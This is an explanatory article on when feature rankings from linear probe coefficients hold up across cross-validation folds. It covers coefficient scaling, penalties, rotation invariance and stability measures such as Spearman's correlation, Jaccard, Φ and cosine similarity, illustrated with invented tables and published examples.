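# When rankings of features by linear probe coefficients are reliable across cross-validation folds

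## What is a linear probe, and what does a ranking of its features claim?

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a label from a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from an input such as a sentence or an image. To find out whether a layer holds the part of speech of a word, for example, researchers run many labelled words through the network, record the layer's activations and fit the probe to predict the labels, leaving the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words.

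For a yes-or-no label the probe is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ)))

The x's are the features, the w's are their coefficients and b is a constant. A label with more than two classes needs one set of coefficients per class. When the label is a number, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ.

The features are often neurons, which Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) define in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* as single dimensions of a representation. By this definition, the language model BERT has 9,984 neurons. Other probes use the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each unit tracks a recognisable concept. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in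 *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, probe such units on several datasets, including one that labels remarks at Californian council meetings as civil or uncivil. Features can also be measurements that researchers design by hand. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier that uses six statistics of an autoencoder unit to predict whether the unit will reappear when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed.

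### Why coefficients need a common scale

Ranking the features means sorting them by the absolute size of their coefficients. On raw data, the ranking depends on the features' units. Suppose a probe predicts how highly readers rate an answer from two features, the answer's length in words and the activation of one neuron. The coefficients are 0.002 per word and 0.5 per unit of activation, so the neuron ranks first. If we measure length in thousands of words instead, its coefficient becomes 2 and length ranks first, though every prediction stays the same.

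The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature. If the standard deviation is 400 words for length and 0.6 for the neuron's activation, the scaled coefficients are 0.002 × 400 = 0.8 for length and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the neuron. Measuring length in thousands of words gives the same scaled coefficient, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The same thing happens with real data in scikit-learn's tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, which predicts the logarithm of hourly wages using a 1985 survey of 534 people. Before scaling, union membership has the largest coefficient, with an absolute value of 0.117, compared with 0.031 for age. After scaling, age, experience and education have the most influence.

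Scaling by the standard deviation is still a convention, and it suits some features better than others. An autoencoder unit that takes the value 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it rises by about ten standard deviations when it fires. Even a small scaled coefficient on such a unit can therefore determine the probe's prediction on the few inputs that activate it.

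### Cross-validation, signal and penalties

A probe with thousands of features can fit its training data closely but predict new examples poorly, so researchers score it on examples it was not trained on. In K-fold cross-validation, they split the data into K parts, called folds, train a probe on all but one fold, and score it on the fold left out. They repeat this with a new probe until each fold has been left out once. With 1,000 examples and K = 5, this gives five probes, each trained on 800 examples and scored on 200. Each probe has its own coefficient for every feature, so there are also five rankings of the features.

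For yes-or-no labels the usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one (ties count half). Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The six statistics in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reach 0.869, while the unit's activation frequency alone reaches 0.610. For numerical labels the usual score is

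R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. On held-out data R² can fall below zero. Signal, in what follows, means how far a probe beats chance on held-out labels by one of these two measures.

Most probes also carry a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Write L(w) for the loss, the probe's misfit on its training data. The three common penalties lead the fit to minimise

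- ridge (also called L2): L(w) + λ Σ wⱼ²
- lasso (also called L1): L(w) + λ Σ |wⱼ|
- elastic net: L(w) + λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σ wⱼ²

where each λ sets the strength of a penalty. Lasso tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero and ridge only shrinks them, so the choice of penalty can alter the ranking. With a penalty, scaling has to come before the fit. In the example above, a ridge penalty would charge the length feature 4λ when the unit is a thousand words and 0.000004λ when it is one word, for the same predictions.

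### Marginal and conditional association

A coefficient describes a feature's conditional association with the label, which is what the feature adds when the other features in the probe stay constant. The marginal association is the relation between the feature and the label when the other features are ignored. In the wage data, wages rise with age, but the coefficient of age is negative because the model compares people of different ages who have the same experience and education.

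Neither kind of association implies the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two small examples. In one, the label is identical to feature A, and feature B is A plus a little noise. B predicts the label very well by itself but adds nothing once A is in the model, so a well-fitted linear probe would put B at the bottom of the ranking. The paper's example of the reverse case is nonlinear, but a linear one is easy to build. If one neuron's activation is the label plus some background noise, and another's is only that noise, the second neuron doesn't predict the label by itself. A probe will still give it a large negative coefficient, because subtracting it removes the noise from the first.

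Which association matters depends on the question. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor needs marginal associations to learn which markers are related to the disease, and conditional associations to learn which test could be dropped without loss. Ewald and colleagues note that no single importance score can give information about both. Conditional associations are also substantially harder to estimate, according to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance.

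Published rankings sometimes combine marginal and conditional criteria. Feldman and colleagues first keep the 16 to 256 autoencoder units whose mean activation differs most between the two classes, which is a marginal criterion. They then fit a lasso probe to those units and rank them by absolute coefficient, which is a conditional criterion. The first step would exclude a unit like the noise neuron.

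### Three claims that rest on a ranking

Ranking neurons by probe coefficients goes back to *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* by Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018). They studied recurrent networks trained for translation and language modelling, and fitted logistic probes with an elastic-net penalty to predict properties such as part of speech. They chose the elastic net because its lasso part picks out individual neurons and its ridge part keeps groups of correlated neurons together. For a single label, such as "verb", they sorted the neurons by absolute weight. For a whole set of labels, they took the top neurons that together held a small percentage of each label's total weight and pooled them. They then raised the percentage step by step and ranked neurons by how early they entered the pool. Durrani and colleagues later applied the method to three pre-trained language models,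 BERT, XLNet and ELMo, and treated the weights as a proxy for each neuron's importance.

Someone who ranks features by importance may be claiming that the top features predict the label, that only these features carry the information, or that the network itself uses them. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues show where that evidence would have to come from.

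Researchers can test whether the top features predict the label by measuring held-out accuracy. With all neurons of the translation network, the probe for English parts of speech was right 93.5% of the time. When the researchers set all but the top 10% of neurons to zero, accuracy was 69.8%; when they kept only the bottom 10%, it was 15.8%. This is decent evidence, but the researchers used the same probe to produce the ranking and to test it, and zeroing inputs with small weights usually changes a probe's output little. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to this design because it confounds probe quality with ranking quality.

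One can claim that no other features carry the information only after examining the features that were left out. Dalvi and colleagues did this by training new probes on small sets of neurons. Accuracy was now 89.1% with the top 10% of neurons and 80.6% with the bottom 10%. The bottom neurons had looked nearly worthless under the old coefficients, but they recovered most of the accuracy once they had coefficients of their own. (Part of speech is easy to predict, since giving every word its most frequent tag is already right 91.6% of the time.) The researchers concluded that the information is spread across the network, though unevenly. A low rank had shown only that a neuron added little to the probe while better ones were available, not how much information the neuron held.

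High probe accuracy does not show that the network uses the features. Belinkov points out that the network and the probe are trained separately, and that the network's own task plays no part in training the probe. Belinkov also cites an experiment in which a property took the same value in every training example, so it could not help the network with its task, yet probes could learn to predict it from the network's activations. The direct test is to change neurons inside the network and watch its output. When Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons in the translation network, removing the top neurons in the part-of-speech ranking damaged the translations less than removing the top neurons in a ranking of those that recur across independently trained networks. It did more damage than removing the bottom neurons in that second ranking. The part-of-speech neurons therefore mattered somewhat for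 translation, but they were not the ones it depended on most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses about which components matter, and that confirming them takes causal interventions or other probing methods.

### Whether single axes mean anything

All three claims assume that it makes sense to rank individual features, which is not obvious for activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons represents each input as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and any other set of perpendicular axes could describe the same points. Suppose a rotation M replaces each activation vector x by Mx. A probe with coefficients Mw then gives the same predictions on the rotated data as the coefficients w gave on the original data, because (Mw)·(Mx) = w·x. The sum of squared coefficients is also unchanged, so the ridge penalty is the same for both.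 Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, uses this to prove that ridge-penalised logistic regression is invariant to rotation. The same holds for logistic regression without a penalty, but not with a lasso penalty.

Rotating the axes can change the ranking even when it leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose two neurons have coefficients 1 and 0.2. Rotating the axes by 90 degrees changes the coefficients to −0.2 and 1, which reverses their order by absolute size but leaves every prediction the same. With a ridge penalty, the predictions stay exactly the same only if the features aren't rescaled again after the rotation, because rescaling changes how strongly the penalty affects each direction. Without a penalty, rescaling doesn't change the predictions either. Good predictions from such a probe are therefore no evidence that the individual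 axes are meaningful, and that evidence has to come from the network.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, whether individual axes have a special status depends on where in the model one looks. Inside each layer's MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately, which singles out those axes. No such function acts on the block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the sets of neurons that control subject-verb agreement. The sets they found among the MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those among the MLP outputs. Two papers could therefore both report "neuron rankings" for the same layer when one ranks MLP activations and the other ranks MLP outputs.

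In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that a few coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, take extreme values. In theory the coordinates should be arbitrary, since every operation reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix that could absorb a rotation. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Models they trained with a different random rotation at every read and write performed essentially as well as normal ones, so the extreme values appear to be an unnecessary by-product of training.

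de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much these axes mean in 12 language models. They matched each of a range of linguistic properties to its single best-correlated unit and checked the correlation on held-out data, first with the original axes and then with rotated ones. The original axes did better than random rotations by 0.018 to 0.054 in average correlation, depending on the type of property. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better still, in every model and for every property type. The coefficients of ridge probes were also concentrated on fewer units along the original axes than along random ones. A ranking of residual-stream dimensions can thus pick up something real, but most of what the network encodes about a property lies along directions that cut across many dimensions, and the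 neuron at the top of the list holds only a share of it.

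## How is a ranking built from several folds, and how is agreement between folds measured?

Five-fold cross-validation gives every feature five coefficients. To report a single ranking, researchers must combine them into one number per feature, and the usual ways of doing this can produce different rankings. They also need a measure of how well the rankings from the five folds agree. Both calculations start from a table with one row per feature and one column per fold.

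### Filling the table

The researcher first splits the data into folds, keeping related examples in the same fold. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) probes the internal states of language models that reason step by step. States from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so the paper assigns whole questions, rather than individual states, to its five folds. Otherwise a probe could score well on held-out states because it had trained on others from the same chain. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which probes a model of protein structure, keeps each protein's residues in one fold for the same reason.

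Next, the researcher scales the features separately for each probe, using means and standard deviations computed from that probe's training examples alone. The same values are used to scale the held-out examples, which keeps the held-out data out of the training. A feature's standard deviation hardly changes from fold to fold if the feature is common, but it can if the feature is rare. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder unit takes the value 1 on ten of 1,000 examples and 0 on the rest. If four of the ten fall into one fold and one into another, the unit fires six times in the training examples of the probe that leaves out the first fold and nine times in those of the probe that leaves out the second. Its standard deviation is 0.086 for the first probe and 0.105 for the second, so a raw coefficient of 2 becomes 0.17 or 0.21 after scaling.

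The researcher then fits the probe and stores its coefficients. Cross-validation software often keeps only the scores, so the researcher has to request the fitted models. The scikit-learn wage tutorial does this. It repeats five-fold cross-validation five times with different shuffles and draws the resulting 25 coefficients per feature as box plots. Rare labels can leave gaps in the table. The protein study skips any fold whose training set has no positive example of the label, so that fold contributes no coefficients.

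### Condensing the coefficients of each feature

Here is an invented table for a probe with four features, all scaled to unit standard deviation.

| Feature | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

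The table below gives seven common summaries of these numbers. The two columns on the right are based on ranking the features within each fold by absolute coefficient, with rank 1 for the largest.

| Feature | Mean | Mean absolute value | Fold SD | Absolute mean ÷ fold SD | Sign-flip rate | Mean rank | Share of folds in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.038 | 21.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 100% |
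| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.038 | 10.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 40% |
| C | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.560 | 0.3 | 40% | 2.4 | 60% |
| D | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 28.3 | 0% | 4.0 | 0% |

Feature C's rank depends heavily on the choice of summary because its coefficient is large in most folds but changes sign. If we average the absolute values, C scores 0.50 and ranks second. If we average the coefficients first and then take the absolute value, the positive and negative coefficients mostly cancel, and C ranks last with 0.14.

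Averaging absolute values prevents positive and negative coefficients from cancelling, so instability raises a feature's score. If a coefficient is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.56, its mean absolute value is about 0.45, although the feature has no consistent relation to the label. In the example, such a feature would outrank B, whose coefficient is close to 0.40 in every fold. Taking the absolute value of the mean avoids this problem. It also gives the same ranking as a single linear probe made by averaging the outputs of the five probes (before any conversion to probabilities). The coefficients of that probe are the mean coefficients, provided all five probes use the same scaling.

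Dividing the mean by the fold SD gives yet another order. D now comes first, ahead of A, because its coefficient barely varies across folds, although it is only a quarter the size of A's. The ratio measures how consistently a coefficient differs from zero, not how much it contributes to the prediction. It resembles a t-statistic, but t-tables don't apply because the five probes share most of their training data.

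The sign-flip rate is the share of folds in which a coefficient's sign differs from the sign of its mean. With five folds, the rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so a rate of zero is weak evidence that the sign is stable. The rate can exceed one half. For example, coefficients of 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 have a positive mean, so four of the five count as flipped. With a lasso penalty, it's best to count coefficients of zero separately, since a feature that drops out of the probe hasn't changed sign.

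Mean rank and selection frequency discard the sizes of the coefficients. Selection frequency is the share of folds in which a feature is in the top-k set or, for lasso probes, has a nonzero coefficient. The top-k version depends heavily on k. B's selection frequency rises from 40% at k = 2 to 100% at k = 3, because B never falls below third place.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability* that the mean rank's squared error, measured against the true ranking, is never larger than the average squared error of the individual rankings. They also simulated data with 20 features whose true order they knew, and ranked the features on 100 bootstrap samples (datasets drawn from the original with replacement). With 30 examples, the average squared error fell from 46.0 for single rankings to 29.5 for the mean rank, which still means that features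 were typically more than five places from their true rank. Increasing the number of examples reduced the error far more than averaging did. With 10,000 examples, the error was 0.52 for single rankings and 0.15 for the mean rank.

### What happens when each fold tunes its own penalty

Researchers often choose the penalty strength λ by cross-validation as well, trying several values within a training set and keeping the one that predicts best. If they repeat this search in every fold, different folds can get different penalties, which changes the scale of all the coefficients.

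The effect is easiest to see for ridge regression with uncorrelated features of unit standard deviation. If the loss is the sum of squared errors over n training examples, then

penalised coefficient = unpenalised coefficient × n / (n + λ)

Suppose there are 800 training examples and a feature's unpenalised coefficient is 0.88 in every fold. In four folds, the selected penalty is λ = 80, which shrinks the coefficient to 0.80. In the fifth, it is λ = 800, which shrinks the coefficient to 0.44. The mean is 0.73 and the fold SD is 0.16, although the unpenalised coefficient is the same in every fold. Every other feature whose unpenalised coefficient is constant across folds shrinks by the same factors, so its ratio of mean to fold SD is also 4.5, regardless of the coefficient's size.

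In this simple case, retuning the penalty doesn't change the signs or ranks within each fold, but it gives folds with a weak penalty more weight in the mean. When features are correlated, changing the penalty can also reorder the coefficients. With lasso, it changes how many coefficients are zero, which alters the selection frequencies.

The wage tutorial includes a version that searches 21 penalty strengths, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, anew in every fold. The protein study uses one fixed penalty throughout, which keeps the folds comparable but doesn't show whether the penalty suits the data. A reasonable compromise is to choose the penalty strength λ once and hold it constant while collecting the coefficients. If λ was chosen with all the data, the held-out scores of these probes will be slightly too good, so the reported AUROC or R² should come from a separate run that tunes inside each training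 set. Retuning in every fold is appropriate for measuring how much the whole procedure varies, including the choice of penalty. In that case, one can divide each fold's coefficients by the length of its weight vector before averaging, which removes differences in overall scale between folds.

### Comparing the rankings of two folds

The standard measure of agreement between two full rankings is Spearman's correlation. If feature j has rank rⱼ in one fold and sⱼ in another, and there are d features without ties, then

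ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rⱼ − sⱼ)² / (d(d² − 1))

Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones −1. For random rankings the expected value is 0.

In the invented table, folds 1, 2 and 3 rank the features A, C, B, D by absolute coefficient, and folds 4 and 5 rank them A, B, C, D. B and C each differ by one place between folds 1 and 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Of the ten pairs of folds, four have identical rankings and six have a correlation of 0.8, so the average correlation is 0.88.

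This high average doesn't reflect the sign changes of C, because a ranking by absolute value treats 0.60 and −0.50 as nearly the same. If we rank the signed coefficients instead, from most positive to most negative, the average falls to 0.68. Anyone who reports a Spearman correlation between folds should therefore say which ranking they used. In lasso probes, all features with a coefficient of zero are tied. The formula above doesn't hold with ties, so we have to give tied features their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

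Often only the top of the list matters. The Jaccard index compares two top-k sets by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the example, the top-2 set is {A, C} in three folds and {A, B} in two. These sets share one of three features, so their index is 1/3. Of the ten pairs of folds, four have an index of 1 and six have an index of 1/3, so the average is 0.60.

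Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, helped establish the practice of averaging such measures over all pairs of folds. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on biological and text data with several ranking methods, including one that ranked features by their squared coefficients in a linear support vector machine, a classifier much like a logistic probe. On a stroke dataset with 208 patients and 4,928 features, this method's squared coefficients had a correlation of 0.82 between folds and a Spearman correlation of 0.70. The ten best features were much less stable, with a Jaccard index of only 0.27, which means that two folds typically shared about four of their top ten.

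The measures can also disagree in the other direction. On a colon cancer dataset with 2,000 genes, ranking by information gain (a marginal measure of association) gave a Spearman correlation of 0.11 but a top-ten Jaccard index of 0.49. A swap at the bottom of the list affects Spearman's correlation as much as one at the top, so when most features are irrelevant, random changes in their order can make the correlation low even if the top features keep their ranks.

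The Jaccard index can also compare ranking methods on the same data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares the top 100 autoencoder units under three marginal measures of how strongly a unit separates reasoning text from other text, and finds substantial overlap between all three. The choice of measure therefore made little difference there, though this doesn't show that the same units would rank highest with different texts.

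### Correcting the overlap for chance

Two sets can overlap by chance, and the expected overlap depends on their size. If two folds each pick k of d features at random, they share k²/d features on average. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to put the chance level of the Jaccard index at k/(2d − k). With 1,000 features, that is 0.005 for top-10 sets and 0.33 for top-500 sets. A Jaccard index of 0.33 would therefore be far above chance for top-10 sets but no better than chance for top-500 sets, and a researcher could raise the index just by choosing a larger k. The formula is only approximate for very small sets. In the example with two features out of four, the exact average for random sets is 0.39, so the observed 0.60 is less impressive than it seems.

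Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 published measures and found none that had all five properties they considered desirable, correction for chance among them. They proposed a new one. Let M be the number of runs (here, folds), d the number of features, p_f the selection frequency of feature f, and k̄ the average number of selected features per run. Then

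Φ = 1 − [ (1/d) Σ s_f² ] / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ], with s_f² = M/(M − 1) × p_f(1 − p_f)

s_f² is the variance, across runs, of whether feature f is selected. It is zero if every run or no run selects the feature, and largest if half of them do. The numerator of the fraction in Φ averages this variance over all features, and the denominator is the expected average if every run picked its features at random. Φ is therefore 1 when all runs select the same set, and 0 on average when they select at random. It can be slightly negative, but not below −1/(M − 1), which is −0.25 for five folds. Unlike some earlier measures, it also works when the runs select different numbers of features, as happens with lasso probes.

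In the example, A is always in the top 2 and D never is, so both have a variance of zero. B and C have selection frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6, so each has a variance of 5/4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. The average variance over the four features is 0.15. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Φ = 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40. Nogueira and colleagues suggest treating values above 0.75 as excellent agreement and values below 0.40 as poor. They took these thresholds from a scale for agreement between human raters, so there is no reason to expect a probe's ranking to become trustworthy at exactly 0.75.

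Φ still depends on the cutoff k. The top-3 set is {A, B, C} in all five folds, so Φ is 1 for k = 3, even though the coefficient of C keeps changing sign. It is safer to report Φ for several values of k, along with the sign-flip rates.

Nogueira and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for Φ. For the top-2 sets in the example, their formula gives a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.57. The derivation assumes many independent runs, and their own experiments mostly used 100 bootstrap samples. Folds aren't independent, because their training sets overlap, and there are usually only five or ten. In *Conformal Stability Measure for Feature Selection Algorithms*, López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and Armañanzas (2024) simulated five to ten independent runs with a known true stability. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 65% to 81% of the time. With five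 folds, the interval is therefore too narrow even without the overlap, and it is better to report Φ as a description of these five probes.

### Comparing whole weight vectors

A probe's coefficients also form a vector, which points in some direction in the space of features. The cosine similarity of two probes with coefficients w and v is

cos(w, v) = Σ wⱼvⱼ / ( √(Σ wⱼ²) × √(Σ vⱼ²) )

The cosine similarity between the coefficient vectors from two folds is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying all of one probe's coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change it, so it stays the same if retuning only rescales the coefficients.

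Cosine similarity also accounts for the signs of the coefficients. In the invented table, folds 1 and 2 rank the features identically by absolute coefficient, so their Spearman correlation is 1. Their cosine similarity is only 0.48, because feature C has a coefficient of 0.60 in one fold and −0.50 in the other. The average cosine similarity over all ten pairs of folds is 0.73, and the lowest is 0.42, between folds 2 and 3.

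A high cosine similarity doesn't establish that the ranking is stable, however, because the largest coefficients dominate it. Suppose a probe has one coefficient of 10 and 99 coefficients of 0.1. If all 99 small coefficients changed sign in another fold, the cosine similarity would still be 0.98. That value mostly reflects agreement on the leading feature and is almost no evidence about the order of the rest. What counts as high also depends on the number of features. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05, so a value of 0.5 is well above chance, but it doesn't show that individual coefficients agree.

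Two probes can also make similar predictions despite a low cosine similarity, if they differ mainly in directions along which the data hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore uses the Mahalanobis cosine, a variant that weights directions by how much the data vary along them. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), a study of linear detectors for AI-generated images, uses the same weighting to compare five refits of a detector. It also reports a Spearman correlation for the detector's associations with 168 visual cues. Reporting both makes sense because a detector's direction can be stable even when the associations used to explain it are not.

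### An audit of educational datasets

A recent example of reporting the spread of coefficients comes from education research. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, examined seven public datasets that researchers use to predict students' results. For three of them, they fitted a linear regression to 100 random training sets, each with 80% of the data, and recorded the mean, standard deviation and sign-flip rate of the ten largest coefficients. Their training sets are thus as large as those of five-fold cross-validation, but there are 100 of them instead of five. They scaled the features within each training set. Some of their results:

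| Dataset | Records | R² | Feature | Mean coefficient | SD over splits | Sign-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 32,593 | 0.47 | number of assessments | 0.175 | 0.005 | 0% |
| OULAD | 32,593 | 0.47 | weeks active online | 0.162 | 0.006 | 0% |
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.24 | past failures | −0.862 | 0.063 | 0% |
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.24 | father's education | 0.199 | 0.086 | 4% |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.04 | previous grade average | 0.669 | 0.123 | 0% |
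| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.04 | age | −0.662 | 0.134 | 0% |

Ma and Zhang conclude that the coefficients are stable in OULAD, a large dataset from online courses, and less stable in two smaller datasets, UCI Student and Higher Ed. This ordering is right, but the raw standard deviations (SDs) exaggerate the differences. Coefficients grow with the scale of the label, which is 0 or 1 in OULAD, a grade from 0 to 20 in UCI Student, and a grade from 0 to 7 in Higher Ed. If we divide by the SD of each label, the largest coefficient SDs among the listed features are about 0.01 for OULAD, 0.03 for UCI Student and 0.06 for Higher Ed. This reduces the ratio between the highest and lowest of the three from more than 20 to about five. The ratio of a coefficient's mean to its SD doesn't depend on the label's scale. For the leading feature, it is 35 in OULAD, 14 in UCI Student and 5 in Higher Ed.

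In Higher Ed, the three largest coefficients never change sign, which supports the claim that each feature has a consistent direction. But their absolute sizes are 0.669, 0.662 and 0.618, with SDs of 0.12 to 0.13, so the data don't settle which feature ranks first. In OULAD, by contrast, the gap between the first and second features is more than twice the SD of either.

A ranking isn't necessarily sensible just because its coefficients have low SDs and no sign flips, as the UCI Student list shows. The dataset records whether a student wants to go on to higher education, and the researchers encoded the answer as two mirror-image columns, one for yes and one for no. These rank third and fourth, with coefficients of 0.270 and −0.270, each with an SD of 0.032. Together they move the prediction as much as a single column with a coefficient of 0.540, which would rank second, ahead of study time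 at 0.393. Every split divides the effect in the same way, so no measure of agreement between splits would detect the problem.

Ma and Zhang also used Spearman's correlation to compare the linear ranking with the feature importances of a random forest, a nonlinear model made of many decision trees. For the top ten features, the correlation averaged 0.82 in OULAD, with an SD of 0.07 across splits. In the other two datasets it averaged about 0.5, with an SD of about 0.24, so the agreement on a single split could have been anywhere from close to almost none.

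The audit tracked the coefficients only over random splits, in which students from the same school appear in both the training and the test data. Training on one of UCI Student's two schools and testing on the other lowered R² from 0.24 to −0.10. The audit therefore shows stable coefficients only for this mix of students and gives no reason to expect the same ranking in another school.

### Ranking sparse-autoencoder units with one fit

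Work on sparse autoencoders often uses cross-validation to tune a probe rather than to compare feature rankings between folds. A forum post describes a typical method for finding the units that represent a concept in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The data were 64 pairs of sentences written for the experiment, with one sentence in each pair about AI and computers and the other about people or traditional methods. An elastic-net probe was trained on the 2,000 autoencoder units, out of about 16,000, with the strongest marginal association with the label. Five-fold cross-validation over the balance between the lasso and ridge penalties selected pure lasso. The final probe gave 82 units nonzero coefficients and classified 88.5% of held-out sentences correctly.

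The post then lists the 82 units by absolute coefficient and uses the coefficients as weights to build a vector that steers the model's output. A unit for innovation and technology ranks first at 0.047, followed by four units between 0.026 and 0.021. A unit for fortune cookies and one for emotional relationships rank eighth and ninth, both at −0.0155. The post doesn't show whether this order would hold with different training sentences. The five-fold cross-validation tested penalties, and the ranking comes from one final fit, so the cross-validation is not evidence that the ranking is stable.

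*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) similarly chooses the penalty of a logistic probe by three-fold cross-validation and takes the 500 units with the largest positive coefficients. It then tests on separate validation data whether each of these units predicts the concept by itself. This doesn't test whether another training set would have led to the same 500 units.

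To test stability with such a recipe, one keeps the selected penalty and refits the probe on each of the five training sets, repeating the initial filter each time because it also uses the labels. A unit that the filter removes gets a coefficient of zero in that fold. This gives a table like the invented one above, with a row for every unit that passed the filter at least once. For the Gemma probe, the table would show in how many folds the fortune-cookie unit has a nonzero coefficient and whether that coefficient stays negative.

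## How much does agreement prove when the folds share most of their data?

Five matching rankings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the five probes train on mostly the same examples. In K-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on K − 1 folds, and any two probes have K − 2 of those folds in common. They therefore share (K − 2)/(K − 1) of their training examples, which is 75% for K = 5 and 89% for K = 10.

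This overlap makes even meaningless coefficients agree. Suppose no feature is related to the label, so every coefficient is pure noise. If each coefficient is roughly an average of small contributions from the training examples, the coefficients of two probes that share 75% of their examples have a correlation of 0.75. The table shows how much agreement to expect from pure noise when the probe has many uncorrelated features.

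| Folds | Shared training examples | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Agreement between folds rises with the number of folds, even though the data stay the same. With five folds, about 53% of pure-noise features have coefficients with the same sign in every fold, compared with 6% if the five probes had been trained on separate data.

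Kalousis and colleagues used ten folds on a stroke dataset with 4,928 features. They found a correlation of 0.82 between squared coefficients, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a top-ten Jaccard index of 0.27. Pure noise with the same overlap would give about 0.79, 0.68 and 0.27, so agreement at this level is no evidence that the ranking reflects more than noise. The features may still be relevant, since the calculation assumes uncorrelated features and the classifier may have predicted well.

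### From the fold SD to the standard error

A coefficient's standard error measures how much the coefficient would vary if researchers collected the whole dataset again. The fold SD is smaller because the probes differ only in which fold they leave out.

Write the coefficient from all n examples as w = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n, where aᵢ is the contribution of example i. Assume that the contributions are independent and have standard deviation σ. This is a good approximation for linear and logistic regression when there are many more examples than features. Then:

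1. The standard error of w is σ/√n.
2. Each fold contains n/K examples, so the average contribution within fold k, written mₖ, has a standard deviation of σ√(K/n). That is √K standard errors.
3. The probe that leaves out fold k has the coefficient (Kw − mₖ)/(K − 1). Between probes, only mₖ changes, and its effect is divided by K − 1.
4. The fold SD is therefore about √K/(K − 1) standard errors.

Solving for the standard error gives

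standard error ≈ (K − 1)/√K × fold SD

The multiplier is 1.8 for K = 5 and 2.8 for K = 10 when the fold SD divides the sum of squared deviations by K − 1. Python's NumPy library divides by K by default, which makes the multiplier √(K − 1), or 2 for K = 5 and 3 for K = 10.

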